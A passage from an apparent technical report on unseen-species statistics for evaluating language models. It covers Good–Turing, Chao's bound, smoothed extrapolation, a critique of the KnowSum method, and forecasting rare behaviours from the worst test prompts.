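plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as n grows. Good–Turing is the first term. In the example, the second term is 15/499,500, or 0.003 percentage points, so correcting the bias would make no practical difference. Lee and Böhme also found that an estimator using all the terms had too much variance to be practical.

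Lee and Böhme then used the fact that the expected missing mass can be written as a huge number of equivalent expressions. Replacing expected counts with observed ones turns each expression into a different estimator, and some are less affected by chance than others. Their genetic algorithm starts from one expression, rewrites it at random, uses the sample to estimate the mean squared error of each version, and keeps the best versions for another round.

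In tests on distributions with known probabilities, the resulting estimators had a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's. They were more accurate than Good–Turing in over 96% of runs when there were at least as many draws as distinct items in the population. In the flaw example, that improvement would reduce the typical error from 0.83 points to 0.74, about as much as 25% more draws would. The search is worth running when each draw is an expensive agent run, but it is simpler to make more draws when they are cheap.

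### An upper limit on the missing mass

Good–Turing gives an estimate, which is about as likely to be too low as too high. Someone deciding whether a model is safe may want a limit that the missing mass is unlikely to exceed. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ F1/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 1,000 draws, the second term is 29 percentage points, so the limit is 33% for an estimate of 4%. Reducing the second term to one point would take about 850,000 draws.

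The limit is so high partly because it holds for every possible distribution. It is also high because the proof allows for three unlucky results at once. McAllester and Schapire treat items with probability above 1/n separately from rarer ones, and allow for a bad result in each group as well as an unlucky count of singletons. Most samples do not have all three.

An evaluator who can make more draws can get a much lower limit from the binomial methods described earlier. The evaluator fixes the list of known flaws after the first 1,000 answers. Each new answer then names a flaw outside the list with a probability equal to the missing mass. If 40 of the next 1,000 answers name flaws that are not on the list, counting repeats, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the missing mass is 5.2%. If none do, the limit is 0.3%.

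Splitting the original sample also works. The evaluator lists the flaws in the first 500 answers and counts how many of the other 500 have a flaw that isn't on the list. This puts an upper limit on the missing mass after 500 draws. The limit also holds after all 1,000, because more draws can't increase the missing mass.

A sample with no singletons still needs such a limit. Its Good–Turing estimate is zero, but a flaw that the model names once in 1,000 answers on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 1,000 answers.

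### New outcomes in a further sample

An evaluator cannot tell from the missing mass how many distinct flaws another 1,000 answers would add, because some of the new answers would name the same flaw. The naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet faced the same kind of question in the early 1940s after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years, and Fisher estimated about 75.

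In 1956, Good and George Toulmin found a formula that doesn't depend on a model of how common the species are. If t is the extrapolation factor, the size of the further sample divided by n, then

new items ≈ F1·t − F2·t² + F3·t³ − F4·t⁴ + … .

For Corbet's butterflies, t is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which comes to 75.

To derive the formula, consider an item that should appear λ times on average in the first sample. If its count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for rare events, it fails to appear in the first sample with probability e^(−λ) and appears in the further one with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The expected number of new items is therefore the sum over all items of

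e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) × (tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …).

But e^(−λ)·λ is the probability that the item appears exactly once in the first sample, e^(−λ)·λ²/2 is the probability that it appears exactly twice, and so on. Adding these over all items gives the expected values of F1, F2 and the other counts, so the number of unseen items that will turn up later can be written entirely in terms of items already seen.

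In the flaw example, 100 further answers (t = 0.1) should produce 3.9 new flaws, very close to 100 times the missing mass. For another 1,000 answers (t = 1), the first four terms give 40 − 15 + 8 − 5, or 28. For another 3,000 (t = 3), they give

120 − 135 + 216 − 405 = −204,

which is impossible. Including more terms would not help. Each flaw seen five times would add 243, so ten of them would raise the total to over 2,200.

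Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) point out in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that this failure comes mainly from variance rather than bias. Under the Poisson model, the full formula is unbiased for every t, and it is the only unbiased estimator. But when t is above 1, the powers of t grow so fast that the result depends mostly on how many items happened to appear four, five or six times. Those numbers provide little information about what remains unseen, and a chance difference of one or two in them can outweigh the rest of the formula.

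### Smoothing the sum

Cutting off the series after a fixed number of terms doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the total for t = 3 is 120 after one term, −15 after two, 201 after three and −204 after four. Orlitsky and colleagues show that for any fixed cutoff there are distributions on which the last term dominates and makes the estimate badly wrong. But the estimates tend to alternate between too high and too low, so averaging over several cutoffs cancels much of the error.

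They choose the number of terms at random and average the results. In the best version they studied, the number of terms follows a binomial distribution with k trials and success probability 2/(2 + t). Here k is half the base-3 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1), rounded up. For 1,000 draws and t = 3, k is 4 and the success probability is 0.4.

| Terms kept | Total at t = 3 | Probability of this cutoff |
|---|---|---|
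| 0 | 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 120 | 35% |
| 2 | −15 | 35% |
| 3 | 201 | 15% |
| 4 | −204 | 3% |
| Weighted average | 62 | |

The smoothed estimate is 62 new flaws in the next 3,000 answers. The evaluator can compute it without drawing random numbers, because the averaging amounts to multiplying each term of the series by the probability of keeping at least that many terms. A flaw seen four times lowers the smoothed total by only 2, compared with 81 for the unsmoothed total.

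Under the Poisson model, adding up the squares of these contributions gives a rough upper limit on the error due to chance. The standard deviation is at most about 30 for the smoothed estimate and 200 for the unsmoothed one. Smoothing also adds some bias, so the true uncertainty in the estimate of 62 may be more than 30.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted had arrived at a similar formula in 1976 while estimating how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use in his surviving works. They used the Euler transform, a standard technique for making alternating series converge faster. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that the result is the same as random truncation with a success probability of 1/(1 + t). With k = 4, the Efron–Thisted estimator predicts 56 new flaws. Researchers had used it successfully for decades before Orlitsky and colleagues proved that it worked for t above 1 and gave a rule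 for choosing k. The next section describes KnowSum, a method that applies this kind of estimator to language models.

### How far ahead a sample can predict

Orlitsky and colleagues measured error relative to nt, the number of new items there would be if every further draw produced a different one. On that scale, the mean squared error of the smoothed estimators is at most a constant times

n^(−1/t),

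whatever the distribution. To keep this quantity at 1%, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of nt, t must be no more than log n / log 100. That is 1.5 for 1,000 draws, 3 for a million and 4.5 for a billion. These figures leave out the constant, so they show only how slowly the range grows. Each further increase of 1.5 in t requires 1,000 times as many draws.

Orlitsky and colleagues also proved that no other estimator can do fundamentally better. For large enough t, every estimator has some distribution on which its error is at least a constant times n^(−c/t), where c is another constant. Without assumptions about the distribution, an estimator can therefore reliably predict the number of new outcomes only up to an extrapolation factor t proportional to log n.

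In *Estimating the Unseen*, Valiant and Valiant (2017) use the counts to reconstruct how many items, including unseen ones, lie in each range of probability, and then calculate the desired quantity from that reconstruction. From a short passage of *Hamlet*, for example, they accurately estimated how many distinct words the whole play contains. They report that an extension of this method can predict how many new items will appear in a further sample of up to about n log n draws. Researchers reached this result and the one for smoothed estimators independently and at the same time.

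The range is even shorter if an evaluator ignores outcomes that would appear only once. Hao and Li, in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, studied how many unseen items will appear at least µ times in the further sample. The largest workable extrapolation factor is then proportional to (log n)/µ. Counting only new flaws that the model would name at least five times therefore cuts the range to about a fifth.

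These results concern the worst case, and the guarantee can be too weak to be useful on a particular sample. With 1,000 draws and t = 1.5, a tenth of nt is 150 items, probably far more than the number of new flaws in the example. A smoothed estimate may be much more accurate than the guarantee implies when most draws repeat known items, as they do here. The limit is still a serious obstacle to long forecasts. Forecasting from 10,000 attempts to a million requires t = 99, while log n is only about 9. Such a forecast has to rely on an assumed distribution, like the parametric forecasts of coverage in the previous section.

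### A lower bound on the total

An evaluator may also want to know how many distinct flaws the model could name in total. No sample can put an upper limit on that number. The program might contain 1,000 more flaws, each of which the model names once in ten million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers would have a 90% chance of including none of them, so the data would usually look the same with or without them. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* makes the problem solvable by assuming that every item has at least a known minimum probability, but an evaluator rarely knows such a minimum.

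A lower bound is possible without that assumption. The statistician Anne Chao showed in the 1980s that the expected number of unseen items is at least

((n − 1)/n) × F1²/(2F2),

where F1 and F2 again stand for expected counts. With the observed counts this is 1,600/30, or about 53, which brings the total to about 253 flaws.

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains the bound using Good–Turing. The unseen flaws have a combined probability of about 4%, and the flaws seen once have an average probability of about 0.075% each. If the unseen flaws had the same average probability, there would be about 53 of them (4/0.075). But unseen flaws are presumably rarer on average than flaws seen once, so it would take more than 53 to make up the 4%.

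Chao's original proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to three sums over all items, where p is an item's probability:

[sum of (1 − p)^n] × [sum of p²(1 − p)^(n−2)] ≥ [sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1)]².

The first sum is the expected number of unseen items. The other two are the expected numbers of doubletons and singletons, apart from factors that depend only on n. Rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

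The estimate is a lower bound only on average. It is calculated from observed counts rather than expected ones, so it can exceed the true total by chance. Chao's 95% interval for the example runs from 224 to 320 flaws. This interval allows for chance variation in the counts but not for the possibility that the unseen flaws are much rarer than those seen only once, so the true total could be far above 320.

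Chao and Colwell also describe an improved bound that uses the items seen three and four times to correct part of the underestimate. In the example, it raises the total from 253 to about 264.

If the unseen items and the singletons have about the same average probability, Chao's figure is a nearly unbiased estimate of the total, even if the common items differ greatly in probability. Under this condition, the figure is also consistent with the forecast for 3,000 further answers. If exactly 53 flaws were unseen, each with a probability of 0.075%, those answers would reveal about 48 of them. The smoothed estimate was 62, and the difference is well within chance error.

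The estimate is sensitive to false singletons. Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, in *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, propose a correction for data with too many items seen once. Evaluations of language models can easily produce such data, because two differently worded answers may describe the same flaw. Suppose that ten of the 40 singletons are rewordings of flaws that the model names often. Merging them leaves 190 distinct flaws, 30 of them singletons. The missing mass falls from 4% to 3%, the estimated number of unseen flaws from 53 to 30, and the total from 253 to 220. An evaluator should therefore read the singletons to check that they are genuine, distinct flaws before using any of these formulas.

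### Problems as species

An ecologist who sets out 50 traps often records only which species each trap caught, because counting every individual may be impractical. A benchmark with 50 attempts per problem gives data of the same form. Each problem is a species, each round of one attempt per problem is a trap, and solving a problem corresponds to catching that species. The probabilities of solving each problem don't have to add up to 1, since one round can solve many problems.

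Ecologists use such data to draw an accumulation curve, which shows how many species they would expect to find with fewer traps. If a species appeared in c of n traps, the probability that it appears in a random group of k of them is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

This is the unbiased estimator of pass@k. Summing it over species gives the accumulation curve, and averaging it over problems gives the benchmark's coverage curve. Ecologists call the procedure rarefaction and use it to compare sites searched with different amounts of effort. An evaluator can likewise use it to compare two models at the same k when one has had more attempts. Chao and Colwell trace its earliest form, for counts of individuals, to 1968.

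Suppose a model has attempted 100 problems in 50 rounds, with one attempt at each problem per round, and has solved 60 of them, including ten that it solved only once. If we leave out one round at random, each of those ten problems has a 1/50 chance of losing its only success, so 49 rounds solve 59.8 problems on average. The last round therefore adds an average of 10/50, or 0.2, problems, and Good–Turing estimates that another round would add about the same number.

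At that rate, the model would need about five more rounds to solve one more problem. That would take 500 attempts in total if the evaluator ran the whole benchmark each round, or 200 if the evaluator ran only the 40 unsolved problems. An ecologist can't save effort this way, because no one can set a trap only for unidentified species.

Chao's formula gives an estimate of (49/50) × 10²/(2 × 5) = 9.8 solvable problems among the unsolved ones, for a total of about 70 solvable problems. The 95% interval is wide because so few problems were solved only once or twice. It runs from 62 to 101, and its upper end is more than the 100 problems in the benchmark.

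Two benchmarks from the previous section show when Chao's figure can serve as an estimate. Both have an average p of 0.1, and no problem on either is impossible. The table applies the formula to the expected results of ten attempts per problem.

| | Every p is 0.1 | p follows Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved after ten attempts | 35% | 47% |
| Solved once | 39% | 26% |
| Solved twice | 19% | 14% |
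| Unsolved but solvable, by Chao's formula | 35% | 22% |
| Total solvable, by Chao's formula | 100% | 75% |

When all the problems are equally hard, the formula gives the right answer. On the second benchmark, it misses a quarter of the problems because the unsolved ones are harder than those solved once. Real benchmarks are usually more like the second, so Chao's figure should be read as a minimum.

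Chao and Colwell also give a formula for extending the accumulation curve beyond the observed data. It treats the 9.8 unsolved but solvable problems as equally hard, with p = 0.02 in the example. Another 50 attempts per problem would then solve about 6 more, for a total of 66, and with further attempts the total would level off at about 70. This prediction can be too low, whereas a fitted beta distribution predicts too many solved problems when some are impossible, as the previous section showed.

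"Coverage" has a different meaning in the ecological literature. For the flaw example, ecologists would define it as one minus the missing mass, or 96%, even though the model has named at most about four fifths of the flaws it could name. For data from traps, they define it as the share of the total detection probability that belongs to species already found. If the 5,000 attempts on the 100 problems included 1,000 successes, coverage would be 60% in the sense used for benchmarks but about 99% in this sense, because nearly all the model's successes are on problems it has already solved.

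## Unseen-species estimates of what language models know

When a language model lists mathematical theorems, it mostly repeats famous ones, and rarer ones may not appear even in hundreds of lists. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used an unseen-species estimator to predict how many theorems a model had yet to name. GPT-4o, for example, named 702, and they estimated with their method, KnowSum, that it knew 1,189. In tests, KnowSum accurately predicted how many new theorems would appear in further answers, up to three times the number already collected. The published totals extrapolate to a hundred times that number, and at that range they depend heavily on chance and on the estimator's settings.

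### How KnowSum works

In KnowSum, an evaluator gives a model the same prompt many times. A verifier removes invalid or invented answers, and a clustering step groups different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras". KnowSum then counts how many distinct items appeared once, twice and so on. From these counts, the Efron–Thisted estimator predicts how many new items a further sample would contain, and KnowSum adds this prediction to the number of distinct items already seen.

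Li and colleagues tested nine models, from an open model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked for 20 theorems 30,000 times and for 50 human diseases 3,000 times, at a temperature of 1. They checked the theorems against Wikipedia, MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications) and ProofWiki (an online collection of proofs), and the diseases against the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue. They set the extrapolation factor t to 100, so the theorem estimates cover up to 60 million further names. The table gives the results for six of the models.

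| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama-3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 |

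Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. But on theorems, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total. All nine date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current models.

### Why GPT-4o overtakes GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 named more distinct theorems than GPT-4o, but KnowSum estimates a higher total for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because GPT-4o was trained on more data. GPT-3.5 also named more theorems exactly once, more exactly twice, and so on for every frequency they examined. But GPT-4o's counts fell more steeply as the frequency increased, and KnowSum's estimate depends on how steeply they fall.

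The estimator uses the counts up to a truncation level k, which Li and colleagues chose from 6, 8 and 10. For both GPT models k was 8. With t = 100, and with F1, F2 and so on as in the previous section, the estimate is

unseen ≈ 7.7·F1 − 26·F2 + 52·F3 − 65·F4 + 52·F5 − 26·F6 + 7.4·F7 − 0.9·F8.

These weights roughly extend the sequence of counts back one step, from the items seen once to the items never seen. Suppose model X names 200 theorems once, 100 twice, 50 three times, and so on, with each count half the one before. Extending this sequence back one step gives 400, and the formula estimates 391 unseen theorems. Model Y names 220 theorems once, 198 twice, 178 three times, and so on, with each count a tenth smaller than the one before. Model Y has more theorems at every frequency, but extending its sequence back one step gives only 244, and the formula estimates 242 unseen theorems.

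The large weights also make the estimate very noisy. Under the Poisson model, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 600 for X and about 1,300 for Y, so the ranking of the two would be mostly luck. GPT-4o's estimated total is 125 theorems higher than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-4o had named two more theorems exactly four times each, with all else unchanged, its estimated total would have been 128 lower, and it would have stayed behind GPT-3.5.

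Li and colleagues' results table gives no error bars, but some of its estimates contradict each other. They estimate that Mistral-7B knows 1,723 diseases of specific body parts but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds. The first group is part of the second, so at least one estimate must be off by more than 220. Their estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is 241 for theorems alone but 203 for theorems, lemmas, laws and similar results combined.

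The GPT reversal also appears under that broader rule, with estimated totals of 2,410 for GPT-4o and 1,703 for GPT-3.5. This gives the reversal some support, but both rules use the same lists, so their results share much of the same random variation.

The alternating weights can also make the estimate zero or negative. KnowSum estimated that Qwen2.5-7B knew no diseases beyond the 763 already seen, which is hard to believe. *UCS* (2026), which uses a similar estimator to help choose examples for a model's prompt, replaces negative results with zero. This avoids an impossible answer but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

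### Three times the sample or a hundred times

Li and colleagues tested their forecasts on answers they had held back. They shuffled the lists, gave the estimator a half, a third or a quarter of them, and compared its prediction with the number of new theorems in the rest. These splits test extrapolation factors up to 1, 2 and 3. Over 100 shuffles, the predictions closely matched the true numbers for every model tested, and a similar test on diseases also gave good results.

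This is good evidence that the method works up to t = 3. The estimator could predict from a quarter of the theorem lists what the other 22,500 would add. An evaluator deciding whether to collect more answers could rely on such a forecast if the prompt and settings stay the same.

The test provides little evidence about t = 100. By the log n limit from the previous section, 600,000 draws guarantee a typical error below a tenth of the further sample only up to t = 2.9, ignoring constants. At t = 100, the further sample is 60 million names, and the guarantee allows an error of about 94% of that, which is too large to be useful. The weight on theorems seen four times also grows from 9 at t = 3 to 65 at t = 100. Li and colleagues used held-out answers to choose k, but a value that works well at t = 3 can be wrong at t = 100.

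They chose t = 100 partly because the estimates level off at around t = 80. The formula levels off for any data because, with k fixed at 8, its weights approach 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1 as t grows, and they are already close to those values by t = 80. The leveling off is therefore not evidence that the models have run out of theorems, so it doesn't justify treating the result as a total.

If a model gives 1,000 answers and each names a different item, the next 100,000 answers could contain nearly 100,000 new items. The estimator predicts only about 7,700, and raising t further would hardly change that. With k = 8, the estimate therefore includes no more very rare items than about eight further samples of the same size would reveal, however large t is.

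Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much k can matter. They gave each model 340 biomedical questions along with the source documents. For each correct answer, they credited the model with all the subject keywords attached to that question's documents. They then estimated how many more keywords further questions would add. The table compares their reported share of keywords seen with the share the formula gives when every keyword appears exactly once.

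| Truncation level k | Share seen if every keyword appeared once | Reported share seen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 15% for both models |
| 8 | 12% | 12% for five models, 14% for one |
| 10 | 10% | 10% for the only model |

The reported shares therefore mostly reflect k rather than differences between the models. For Mistral-7B, the published total of 6,596 is almost exactly what the formula gives if each of the 630 observed keywords appeared only once. A sample with no repeats is compatible with any larger total, so it can't show that the observed keywords covered a tenth of the model's knowledge.

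Other estimators may do better within the range that evaluators can test. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, estimate how many items have each probability by finding the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely, without assuming a particular shape for it, such as a beta distribution. To test the method, they chose 60 of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets at random and predicted how many new words would appear in samples from the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the smoothed estimators, especially for t of 1 or more.

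The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they gave it an outside estimate of Shakespeare's total vocabulary, 66,534 words. The test also reaches only a t of about 1.6, because only 94 sonnets remain. The comparison shows that KnowSum's final step could probably be improved, but it doesn't make a forecast at t = 100 any more reliable.

### What a list of theorems measures

The estimated total is 1,331 theorems for Llama-3-3B and 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap is probably due to Claude's lists varying much less, since few people who had used both models would say that the smaller one knows more mathematics. Claude named the Pythagorean theorem, Fermat's last theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems 4,994 times each, which suggests that all three appeared in nearly every list.

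Those figures also suggest that Claude produced about 5,000 lists, not 30,000. The number of valid names differed even more between models. The published frequencies imply about 536,000 for GPT-4o and about 17,000 for Mistral-7B, although Mistral-7B named more distinct theorems (753 against 702). Setting t to 100 multiplies these unequal samples by the same factor, so the totals refer to very different amounts of further sampling. A fairer comparison would use rarefaction to find how many distinct theorems each model names in the same number of valid answers.

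The estimated total also depends on the prompt and sampling settings. Li and colleagues' full prompt told models to aim for variety and include rarer theorems. Removing those instructions lowered both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, as did asking for ten names per list instead of 20, lowering the temperature to 0.7, or discarding unlikely tokens. They therefore used the settings that produced the most theorems. This is a sensible way to look for hidden knowledge, but a model's knowledge stays the same when the prompt changes, so the estimated total can't be a direct measure of it.

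Names in the same list are not independent draws. A model that has named one theorem about graphs may name several more, so a single unusual list can produce many singletons. Forty singletons spread across 40 lists are therefore better evidence of unseen theorems than 40 from four lists. An evaluator can allow for this by treating each list as a trap, as in the previous section, and counting the lists in which each theorem appears. Li and colleagues shuffled whole lists in their validation, so their results up to t = 3 hold despite this dependence.

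A model can also know things it rarely or never says. *Inside-Out* compared what three open-weight models expressed in their answers with what their internal computations encoded, and found an average gap of 40%. In some cases a model knew the answer perfectly by the internal measure but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts. An answer the model almost never produces would not appear in KnowSum's counts.

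Li and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite problem, that a model can know a theorem's name without understanding the theorem. They limit their claims to knowledge that an evaluator can count and verify, and leave proof techniques and similar abilities for future work. To measure knowledge of theorems more directly, an evaluator could pool the names produced by all nine models and ask each model to state every theorem on the list. All the models would then be tested on the same items, and their scores would depend more on what they know than on how varied their answers are.

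Variety is itself worth measuring when the user wants many different answers. Someone who repeatedly asks a model for security flaws gains nothing from a flaw that the model could recognise but never outputs. A KnowSum forecast for the same prompt at t = 2 would be directly relevant to them, unlike a total for everything the model knows about security.

### Mistakes in verification and clustering

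The verifier and the clustering step determine which items count as singletons, so small mistakes in either can greatly change the total. The next table shows the effect of a single mistake in the theorem experiment with k = 8.

| Mistake | Effect on counts | Change in total at t = 1 | Change in total at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting one invented name, or counting an unusual name for a common theorem as new | One more singleton | +2 | +9 |
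| Splitting a theorem named twice into two theorems | Two more singletons, one fewer doubleton | +4 | +43 |
| Merging two different theorems, each named once | Two fewer singletons, one more doubleton | −4 | −43 |

Fifteen invented theorem names that each appeared once would be enough to produce GPT-4o's whole lead over GPT-3.5, but fifteen mistakes among theorems that a model names thousands of times would not affect the estimate of unseen theorems.

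Li and colleagues' checks for theorems were probably least reliable for rarer names, which mattered most. When a name matched a page in Wikipedia or ProofWiki, they identified the theorem by the page's title, so different names for the same page counted as one theorem. When the match came from MathSciNet, they used the search query instead. They corrected differences in formatting and spelling, but two differently worded names for the same theorem could still count as two. They searched Wikipedia first, so only names without a match there reached MathSciNet, and those are likely to be rarer.

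The verifier also accepted some answers that aren't theorems. Mistral-7B's eight most frequent "theorems" include "List of Theorems" (574 times) and "Theorem" (279 times). Both passed the stricter rule, which required only that a matched name contain the word "theorem". Because these two are so common, they add only 2 to the number seen, but similar mistakes among rare answers would each add about 9 to the estimate.

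The disease experiment seems to have the opposite problem. Its software accepted any name at least 90% similar to a catalogue entry, so it could easily confuse "Maturity-onset diabetes of the young type 1" with "type 2", which differs by one character. Qwen2.5-7B's results show 3,295 mentions of type 1 in 3,000 lists, and GPT-4o's show 4,874 mentions of hepatitis. Some of the extra mentions may be repeats within a list, but others are probably different diseases that the software merged.

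Free text makes clustering harder still, because no catalogue lists the possible answers. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to describe a use for language models, and another 1,000 times to invent a dream job for a language model. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two answers as the same if the distance between their lists was below a threshold. A low threshold leaves paraphrases as separate singletons, while a high one merges different ideas.

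The share of items seen stayed between 20% and 25% for the top six models at all four thresholds tested. The estimated totals may have been less stable. A higher threshold reduces both the number of items seen and the estimated total, so their ratio can stay constant while both change a great deal. An evaluator should therefore report the totals for several thresholds.

For some kinds of knowledge, it may be unclear what counts as a singleton. Two programs can use the same idea with different code, and a single proof can combine several techniques. In a talk about KnowSum, Li (2025) lists defining such singletons and detecting them automatically among the open problems.

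### Prompts, meanings and facts in training data

Researchers have used the same estimators to count several other things. Li and colleagues mention an early example, first released in 2023, in which Milad Nasr and others extracted memorised training text from language models and used Good–Turing to estimate how much more the models had memorised.

In October 2026, Spangher, Ho and colleagues applied Chao's estimator to prompts to find out how much better a model would perform with the best possible prompt (*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*). They broke prompts into units, the smallest pieces of text that reliably improve the model's performance, such as an instruction to avoid filler words. They took the units from web searches, a language model's suggestions and prompts that another program had optimised.

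To estimate the number of units they had not found, they used a version of Chao's formula with less bias:

F1(F1 − 1) / (2(F2 + 1)).

In the previous section's example of security flaws, this gives 49 unseen flaws instead of 53. Spangher and colleagues then fitted a curve to the improvement from the units they had found and extended it to the estimated total. Partway through a search, the extended curve predicted the remaining improvement with an error of about 5%.

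In past searches, the curve also predicted the effect of up to eight further units with negligible error. This supports short forecasts, but one unseen unit with an unusually large effect could make a long forecast wrong, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge. They match units by shared words, so paraphrases can inflate the estimate. Each source also supplies its units in one batch, so the draws are not fully independent. The upper limit applies only to prompts made from units these three sources could supply.

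Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, count the distinct meanings among a model's answers to one question. A model that gives many different answers is more likely to be wrong, so the count can serve as a warning. Often it is practical to sample only a few answers, which will miss some meanings. One correction divides the number of meanings seen by one minus the Good–Turing missing mass. If five answers contain three meanings and two of these appear only once each, the missing mass is 2/5 and the corrected count is 3/0.6, or 5. The correction assumes all meanings are equally likely.

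Pan and colleagues combined a version of this correction with a measure of how closely the answers agree in meaning. They compared the results with the number of distinct meanings in 100 answers, using models with up to 8 billion parameters and questions from five datasets. The table gives the average error.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the meanings seen | 4.18 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
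| Good–Turing correction | 3.66 | 3.30 | 1.43 |
| Combined method | 2.86 | 3.01 | 1.14 |

With five answers, Good–Turing alone removed only about an eighth of the error, because five answers contain little information about frequencies. The combined method removed about a third. But methods that counted more accurately were not always better at detecting wrong answers. The combined method had the best average detection score with five answers, but with ten it did slightly worse than a simple measure of how spread out the observed answers were.

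Unseen-species estimates can also treat the training data as the sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, considers facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as an obscure person's birthday. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear only once, Good–Turing implies that about 20% of birthday statements drawn from the same source would be new to the model. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, must assign roughly that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell the true ones from the many plausible false ones, so it will state false birthdays at a rate of about 20%.

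*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a later paper by Kalai and others, extends the analysis to models that can decline to answer. It also uses a tighter guarantee for Good–Turing than the one in the previous section. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N draws differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N).

At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 16 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 0.5 points with a million. Training data contain so many facts that sampling error hardly matters here, but it is the main source of error in most evaluations of a model's outputs.

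The i.i.d. assumption is a bigger concern for training data because websites copy one another. A fact with a single original source may appear dozens of times. Copying turns singletons into repeated facts, which lowers the estimated missing mass without adding information about how many facts are absent. Removing duplicate pages before counting would help, but the estimate would then depend on which pages the software treats as duplicates, just as KnowSum's totals depend on which theorem names it treats as the same.

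## Forecasting rare behaviour on prompts that were not tested

More attempts on the tested prompts do little to help forecast behaviour on the billions of others that users may send after a release, because p can change greatly from one prompt to the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Unseen-species estimators do not help, because nearly every prompt is different and the missing mass of prompts is therefore close to 100%.

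The evaluator can still use the variation in p across the tested prompts, especially the highest values. An attempt now counts as a success if the output shows the behaviour in question, even if that behaviour is harmful.

### The worst prompts

The prompt most likely to produce a behaviour can matter more than all the others together. Suppose users send a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, and one prompt that has a 50% chance. If each is sent once, the million prompts produce the behaviour 0.001 times on average, and the single prompt produces it 0.5 times. Anyone who sends that single prompt twice has a 75% chance of seeing the behaviour.

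A large deployment also tends to contain worse prompts than a small test. On average, 100,000 random prompts include one from the worst 0.001% of all prompts. A test set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, and making more attempts on the same 1,000 prompts does not raise that chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst deployed prompt will be from the worst prompts in a test set. They first estimate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score,

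score = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. Values of p of 0.01%, 1% and 50% become scores of −2.2, −1.5 and 0.4. Every possible score corresponds to a p between 0 and 1, so a forecast made in scores can never exceed 100%.

Next they take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival at each, which is the share of all prompts that score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 scores this is 1/1,000, for the second highest 2/1,000, and so on. Ordinary linear regression then fits a line to these ten points,

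log survival = a × score + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. For the worst of n prompts, survival is about 1/n, and solving for the score gives

score of the worst prompt = −(log n + b)/a.

With a slope a of −2 and an intercept b of −10.91, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | p for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.00 | 0.06% |
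| 10,000 | −0.85 | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.45 | 79% |

Even if the worst of the 1,000 test prompts were tried 1,000 times, there would be a 54% chance of never seeing the behaviour. But the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce it in about half of attempts.

The same line gives the chance that the behaviour appears at all, which is about 4% if users send 1,000 prompts once each and 97% if they send 100,000. The 1 in 10,000 prompts most likely to produce the behaviour account for about two thirds of the expected occurrences, and a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of those prompts.

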